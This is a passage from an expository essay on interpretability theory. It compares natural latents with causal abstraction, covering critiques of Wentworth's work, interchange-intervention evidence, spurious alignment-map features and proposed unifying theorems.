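Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the second complaint with two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, you can tell the side from either one. A physicist could equally well use the centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, but the distance vector gives no information about the side. Wentworth replied that the structure of space and time strongly favours variables that describe small local regions. One of the reviewers remained doubtful, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even for many particles.

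Wentworth defended the informality of the proofs by arguing that formalising too early wastes effort when the right definitions are still unknown. This was reasonable, and the definitions did change. But the reviewers had warned that informal arguments hide mistakes, and the 2025 proof about stochastic latents contained a flaw even though it was written out in full. Lorell's replacement meets a much higher standard because a computer has checked it.

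The longest-standing criticism is the lack of experimental results. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that Wentworth had developed the theory to test the hypothesis and had sounded optimistic about experiments three times in 2021, but still had no major results. He replied that he runs experiments to help him find the right answer, not to produce a defensible demonstration, and that it was hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing for the details he was still working out. The image editor supports this second point, since its developers learned little from its failure, but this difficulty also leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check.

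Newer criticism concerns the theory's scope. Commenters on the 2025 update argued that natural latents clarify a few toy cases, but that human concepts have many kinds of structure, which a single definition is unlikely to capture. One suggested that concepts such as humour and love depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not find them natural. This commenter acknowledged not following the research in detail since mid-2024.

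Another commenter's point about learning raises a sharper problem. Suppose one part of the world is a list of 100 random bits, and the other shows whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of 50 of those bits is even. That even-or-odd fact is an exact natural latent, and any network that predicts the second part from the first must compute it. But gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps. The number of steps needed for problems like this grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, so in practice training would never find the answer. Whether minds learn a natural latent therefore depends on how they learn, which neither condition covers.

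### Which theory has more empirical traction

Researchers have tested causal abstraction far more than natural latents. Several groups have used interchange interventions on systems ranging from tiny hand-built networks to language models with billions of parameters, and they share a benchmark and a public competition. The closest experiments for natural latents are one rough success on a digit generator and an image editor that failed, both by the researchers who proposed the theory. Part of this gap is due to a difference in effort, as Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten people work full-time on natural abstractions.

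Interchange interventions have also produced clear failures, which shows that the method can count against a hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues' test for carrying the one and Li and colleagues' test of name lookup in Gemma-2 both gave evidence at least partly against plausible hypotheses. A high score is weaker evidence, because a flexible enough alignment map may find variables that the network doesn't use, as Arad and colleagues warn.

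However, each failure counts only against a hypothesis about a particular network. Causal abstraction's central equation defines what a faithful simplification is, so no experiment can falsify it. Experiments could undermine the expectation that trained networks usually run algorithms simple enough for people to state, and the evidence so far is mixed. Causal abstraction has proved useful as a method but has not been confirmed as a theory of how networks or minds form abstractions.

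Wentworth's hypothesis is riskier because it predicts what a wide range of learners will represent. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an earlier summary of his views, reports that he gave about 70% odds to one such prediction, that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values. This prediction could be wrong, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a representation of human values is simple, or whether it is the right one.

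A smaller prediction would be easier to test. Wentworth has mentioned designing toy environments with known natural latents and training systems in them. Using the pictures with two shared green lines, researchers could train many networks to predict Bob's picture from Alice's while letting each network pass only three bits from one stage to the next. Three bits are enough for the green lines and one of Alice's purple lines, so the experiment would show whether training itself discourages networks from keeping useless information. If they routinely kept the purple line, as the vision networks kept properties they weren't trained to estimate, the informal argument for convergence would apply only to learners whose training explicitly penalizes storing information.

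## Whether the two theories can be unified

No published theorem appears to connect natural latents with causal abstraction, though a search could have missed one. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper contains no interventions and cites no work on causal abstraction. The derivations in this section are therefore original unless a source is cited.

Any such theorem would have to assume more than a joint distribution. Three different processes can put the same green line in Alice's and Bob's pictures, so the natural latent alone doesn't determine the effect of an intervention. More broadly, it is generally impossible to infer the results of interventions from observations without further assumptions. This result is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Xia and Bareinboim cite in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025).

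### What Wentworth kept from causal abstraction

Natural latents grew out of work on causal abstraction. Many posts in Wentworth's early series *Abstraction 2020* are about causal models. In one of them, *Causal Abstraction Toy Model*, a medical sensor takes several readings of a quantity, averages them and displays the average with a little extra error. Wentworth merges the readings into a single list, then replaces the list with its average. These steps correspond to the variable merge and value merge in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023).

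The simplified model handles interventions well because all sets of readings with the same average have the same effect on the display. But the model can still mislead someone who uses the average as evidence about the true value. Suppose each reading is off by at most 1, and every error in that range is equally likely. Readings of 9.2, 9.9 and 10.9 show that the true value lies between 9.9 and 10.2. Readings of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 have the same average but show only that the true value lies between 9.1 and 10.9.

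Wentworth therefore prefers a summary that keeps everything the readings reveal about the true value, and also whatever affects the display. He calls this summary natural because it still works when the sensor is part of a larger model. Given the summary, the individual readings add no information about the rest of the model, which is a form of mediation.

*How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs* applies the same idea to any causal model without loops. A summary can replace a variable if it keeps everything relevant to distant variables. In a digital circuit, for example, distant components depend only on whether a wire's voltage is high or low. Every mechanism that used the exact voltage must then use the same substitute value, such as the supply voltage for any "high" wire. Otherwise, a component that compares two copies of the voltage might detect a difference that doesn't exist.

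In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth reviewed Beckers and Halpern's work. He accepted their basic equation and their derivation of the intervention map from the state map, but doubted their conjecture that strong τ-abstractions are constructive. His example was a fluid made of particles. The density at a point depends on whichever particles are there, so no fixed group of particles corresponds to it. The example was later withdrawn in a reply in the comments because the fluid model isn't a τ-abstraction of the particles, which suggested that τ-abstraction applies less widely than it had seemed. The same reply contains another proposed counterexample, in which a random shuffle determines where each variable is stored, but nobody in the discussion confirmed it.

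He also considered a weaker test for summaries like total cholesterol, in which "set the total to 6" could mean choosing at random from the combinations of LDL and HDL that occur with a total of 6. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) uses the same kind of randomised intervention. The theories already overlap here, because the joint distribution determines how an intervention on the summary works in the detailed model.

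The intervention then has a definite average effect, which depends on the population. With the earlier numbers, the average risk is 2 if half the people with a total of 6 have levels of 5 and 1 and the other half have levels of 3 and 3, but 3.6 if 90% have levels of 5 and 1. Xia and Bareinboim also extend causal abstraction to summaries of this kind, where one high-level intervention stands for several low-level ones with different effects.

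By the time Wentworth and Lorell published their theorems, they had kept mediation, added redundancy and dropped interventions.

### Natural latents between causes and effects

One way to bring interventions back is to make their results an observable. In hierarchical equality, B₁ is not a natural latent over the four shapes. The observables could instead be the first pair and a table of the answers it produces when combined with each of the nine possible second pairs.

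If the first pair match, the table has "true" for the three matching second pairs and "false" for the other six. If they don't match, every entry is reversed. These are the only two possible tables, so either observable reveals whether the first pair match. Once that is known, the table is fixed, so the shapes give no further information about it. B₁ is therefore an exact natural latent.

The same construction works for any cause whose effects an experimenter can list in every context. It groups causes that have identical effects, which is also the idea behind causal feature learning, developed by Chalupka and colleagues. Saulus and colleagues describe that work as a search for large-scale causes and effects in detailed measurements. In the cholesterol example, the construction groups people by LDL minus HDL rather than total cholesterol. Someone with an LDL of 5 and an HDL of 1 is grouped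 with someone with an LDL of 6 and an HDL of 2, because both have a risk of 4. If the effects are random, the table can list their probabilities.

In this setting the two theories agree exactly. Suppose a high-level model replaces the cause with a summary and leaves the contexts and outputs unchanged. The model passes causal abstraction's test only if causes with the same summary have the same effects in every context. Any summary that passes must therefore determine the table, whose value is the natural latent. The natural latent also passes, so it is the coarsest summary that does. It is easy to find here because the table is a function of the cause.

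Here, an error in the natural latent can also be converted into a bound on the error of the causal abstraction, which isn't possible in general. Suppose a summary of the cause has a mediation error of ε bits, meaning that it leaves ε bits of uncertainty about the table. If the answers are yes or no, and the experimenter chooses the cause and the context independently, a high-level model that gives the most likely answer for each summary and context is wrong in at most a fraction ε/2 of the interventions. This is because the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is at least twice the chance that the best guess is wrong. For hierarchical equality, a constant summary has a mediation error of 0.918 bits, so the bound is 46%, while the actual share of wrong answers is 33%.

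The table describes only behaviour, which is the main limitation. The rival circuit with D₁ and D₂ gives the same answers as the circuit with B₁ and B₂, so it has the same tables and natural latent. A network that had memorised all 81 answers would also have the same tables and latent.

A researcher can avoid this problem by building the tables from interventions inside the network. Changing D₁ never changes the answer, so the natural latent between D₁ and its table is a constant. In the small network that computes the score |p − q| − 0.9(p + q), suppose the first observable is the two hidden units for the first pair, and the second is the table of answers as the second pair's units take each value that some input produces. The answers depend only on whether p is 0, so the natural latent is again B₁, and nobody had to propose it in advance.

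Someone still had to choose the units, the interventions and the output. If the table lists scores instead of answers, the natural latent is p itself, which also records how different the two shapes are. No one can list every context for a language model, and an incomplete table merges causes that differ only in the contexts it leaves out.

The exact result is easy to prove, but it applies only to causes with identical effects, which are rare in practice. If diets have risks of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and so on, each is close to the next, but the first and last may be far apart. A more useful theorem would specify when causes with similar effects have a good approximate natural latent that doesn't depend on where someone draws the boundaries between groups. Researchers could tabulate causes and effects for parts of a trained language model, then check whether the groups of causes with similar effects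 match the variables that interchange interventions support.

### Restricting alignment maps

The more flexible an alignment map is, the greater the risk that it finds variables the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can do this. Requiring a variable to be a natural latent between parts of the network might rule out some of these false matches.

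Their simplest example is a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron with no outgoing connections that records the subject's gender as −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction in activation space that controls the verb.

Suppose that direction has the value −0.5 for a singular subject and +0.5 for a plural one. The base sentence is about a man and the source is about a woman. Copying the combined direction adds 1 to both coordinates. The verb's coordinate goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and the model writes "are", so the intervention makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb.

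The two observables can instead be the layer with the added neuron and a later layer. If no other part of the network records gender, and men and women are equally common in the sentences, the later layer leaves one full bit of uncertainty about gender. Redundancy therefore fails, and the test correctly rejects gender as a natural latent.

A real language model is harder to test because it also uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". Its later layers probably record gender through other neurons, so gender would be redundant even though the added neuron does nothing. Setting that neuron at random would show that it does nothing, because the later layers would contain no information about the random value. But the alignment map copies the combined direction, which affects later layers. A researcher would have to test the direction's two components separately, and wouldn't know in advance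 what they are in a trained network.

A more basic obstacle also arises if transformers are injective, meaning that different inputs produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues assume this, citing earlier work. If it holds at every layer, each layer determines the whole input, and the input determines each layer. The exact natural latent between any two layers is therefore the whole input.

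When a network preserves its entire input, the redundancy and mediation conditions cannot pick out a concept. Every fact about the input is redundant, whether or not the network uses it, and every summary that omits part of the input fails mediation. In hierarchical equality, the 81 inputs have 6.34 bits of entropy. If a network preserved them all, B₁ would account for 0.92 bits, leaving a mediation error of 5.42 bits.

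Adding noise to a trained network could help. Wentworth's early definitions relied on noise between distant parts of a system to remove detail, and trained networks normally have very little noise. Suppose a researcher adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the activations in both layers. A yes-or-no feature that shifts an activation by 4 in either direction can still be read from each layer with less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty. A feature that shifts it by 0.1 adds less than 0.001 bits to the information the layers share, so a latent can leave it out with little error.

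The natural latent would then consist roughly of the strongest features. But a feature can be strong without affecting the behaviour in question. For example, gender might be a strong feature but have no effect on the choice between "is" and "are". The researcher's choice of noise level would also determine how much detail the latent contains. Features of intermediate strength would remain a problem, and many weak ones could add up.

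Another option is to use parts that contain less information. The final answer contains too little, because the natural latent between a layer and the answer is just the answer. A researcher could instead compare activations from pairs of sentences whose subjects are both singular or both plural but which otherwise have nothing in common. Whether the subjects are singular would then be a natural latent, provided it can be determined from the activations. But this works only because the researcher used that concept to choose the pairs.

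The idea that natural latents can filter out false alignments remains a conjecture, and the exact version fails if transformers preserve their inputs. The conjecture could be tested on the spurious variables that Sutter and colleagues report in language models for choosing verb forms and for adding two-digit numbers. Researchers could add various amounts of noise and measure these variables' mediation and redundancy errors, then do the same for genuine variables in networks with known algorithms. If no choice of noise and parts separates the two groups, the approach doesn't work.

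### A common mathematical language

Lorenz and Tull express causal abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They draw a causal model as a string diagram, with wires for variables and boxes for mechanisms. A query is a process built from these pieces, such as one giving the distribution of the outputs for any input and any setting of a variable Z.

As with an exact transformation, translating before running a query must give the same result as translating afterward. A family of translations with this property is called a natural transformation, a term unrelated to natural latents.

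This condition covers constructive abstraction, exact transformations, abstractions based on interchange interventions, and the distributed variables that DAS searches for. Lorenz and Tull find that these definitions translate queries in different directions. An exact transformation starts with a particular low-level intervention, such as "set LDL to 5 and HDL to 1", and translates it upwards. A downward abstraction starts with a general high-level query, such as the effect of setting a variable to any value, and finds the low-level query that implements it. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many common definitions.

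Lorenz and Tull introduce a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism must match its own piece of the low-level diagram. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, independently defined abstractions as natural transformations. Lorenz and Tull say that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction, and that the corrected version describes the stricter kind.

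Mediation and redundancy can be stated in the same language as Lorenz and Tull's causal models, which belong to a Markov category. Processes in such a category can include chance, and variables can be copied or discarded. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (2019) explains that copying and discarding are enough to develop a substantial part of probability theory. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that the resulting string diagrams can express conditional independence and standard concepts in causal reasoning.

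A diagram of mediation copies Λ and sends one copy to a process that produces X₁ and the other to a separate process that produces X₂. Redundancy also requires a way to express that Λ is a function of X₁. Markov categories can express this condition because they define a process as deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the process twice. A coin toss is not deterministic by this definition because two tosses can differ. Wentworth and Lorell's diagram Λ ← X₁ → Λ expresses the same condition.

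Their exact theorem, that a mediator Λ determines every redundant variable Λ′, then has a proof that uses only diagrams:

1. Read Λ′ once from X₁ and once from X₂. By redundancy, the two readings always match.
2. By mediation, each reading comes from a separate process applied to its own copy of Λ.
3. Discard either reading. What remains is the joint distribution of Λ and Λ′ in both cases, so the two processes are the same.
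4. Running this process twice on copies of Λ therefore always gives matching results. The process is deterministic, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

The proof never uses numerical probabilities, so it also applies to models that record only which outcomes are possible. It doesn't extend directly to the quantum models that Lorenz and Tull include in their framework, because quantum states can't be copied.

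The two theories can also be connected more directly. Suppose a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a low-level one, and each of two high-level variables is computed from its own group of low-level variables. If the two groups are independent given a latent, so are the high-level variables, because each depends on only one group. The latent is therefore a mediator in the high-level model too, and it determines any natural latent between the two variables. For example, if the high-level model records only whether each of two distant chunks of a gas is above 50 °C, the natural latent is whether the gas is above 50 °C, which its temperature determines.

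The argument also holds after any intervention that the abstraction covers, provided the latent is still a mediator in the new distribution. It shows that constructive abstraction preserves mediation, but constructive abstraction may not preserve redundancy, because a high-level variable may discard the information its group carried about the latent. The argument also doesn't show that any natural latent is a good causal variable. Showing this would require a condition on the high-level mechanisms that, together with naturality, implies the equation for abstraction. A version for approximate latents would also need a way to track errors in bits through the diagrams, which the basic language doesn't provide.

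### Learning causal variables from several environments

Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn causal variables, and the relations between them, from raw data such as images. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between structural causal models*, describes learning high-level causal representations as the field's central task. Researchers often use data from several environments in which interventions or other changes have altered some causal mechanisms.

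The green line example shows how much this can add. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether Alice's picture has the line, and does the same for Bob's picture in a separate experiment. The table gives the natural latent between the pictures in each experiment.

| How the pictures are made | Coin decides Alice's line | Coin decides Bob's line |
|---|---|---|
| Bob copies Alice | The green line | A constant |
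| Alice copies Bob | A constant | The green line |
| Both trace a stencil | A constant | A constant |

The two experiments together distinguish the three processes. If a latent remains natural after a randomised intervention on one part, then that part affects the other, at least in this example.

The theory of natural latents determines a latent's information but not how to divide that information into variables. Different environments can help with this gap too. For example, the pictures with two independent green lines, A and B, have a two-bit natural latent. Apart from the choice of labels, two yes-or-no variables can describe it in only three ways: A and B, A and C, or B and C, where C records whether exactly one line is present. In the original data, the two variables in each description are independent, so nothing favours one description over the others.

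If B is present 90% of the time in a second environment, A and B are still independent, but A and C are not, because C is usually the opposite of A. In a third environment, where A is present 90% of the time and B half the time, B and C are dependent. A and B are the only pair that is independent in all three environments. A researcher who knows that the real variables are independent in every environment can therefore identify them, though she still has to name them.

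The same approach might help separate "clean" from "looks clean" in the reports on a room. It would require environments that change one without changing the other, and assumptions about how the two relate, since cleaning a room usually improves its appearance.

The existing result that comes closest to connecting the two theories is Saulus and colleagues' proof that hidden factors can form a high-level causal model. The proof uses no redundancy condition. But when a single factor depends on one group of variables and affects another, and the groups have no other connection, the factor mediates between them. It is also a function of its causes, so it is a natural latent between the two groups if its effects also reveal its value.

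A factor with many effects can easily meet this condition. Suppose the factor is the switch behind the lamp panel, and the panel now has ten lamps. Together the lamps leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the switch, compared with 0.47 bits for one lamp. The same variable is then both a high-level causal variable and very nearly a natural latent.

This argument covers only one factor at a time. When several factors affect the same variables, each mediates only part of the dependence between them, and a latent for the whole system may combine all the factors. Extending the argument to several factors would require proving that, given enough interventions, each factor is a natural latent conditional on the others, and that the factors together still form a causal abstraction.

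Saulus and colleagues' networks for recognising numbers divisible by 6 would be a good test case. Researchers could learn the factors, estimate the mediation and redundancy errors between each factor's causes and effects, and then intervene to check whether the factors predict the network's output. If factors with low errors predicted the output under intervention no better than factors with high errors, naturality would be a poor guide to causal variables, at least in these networks.
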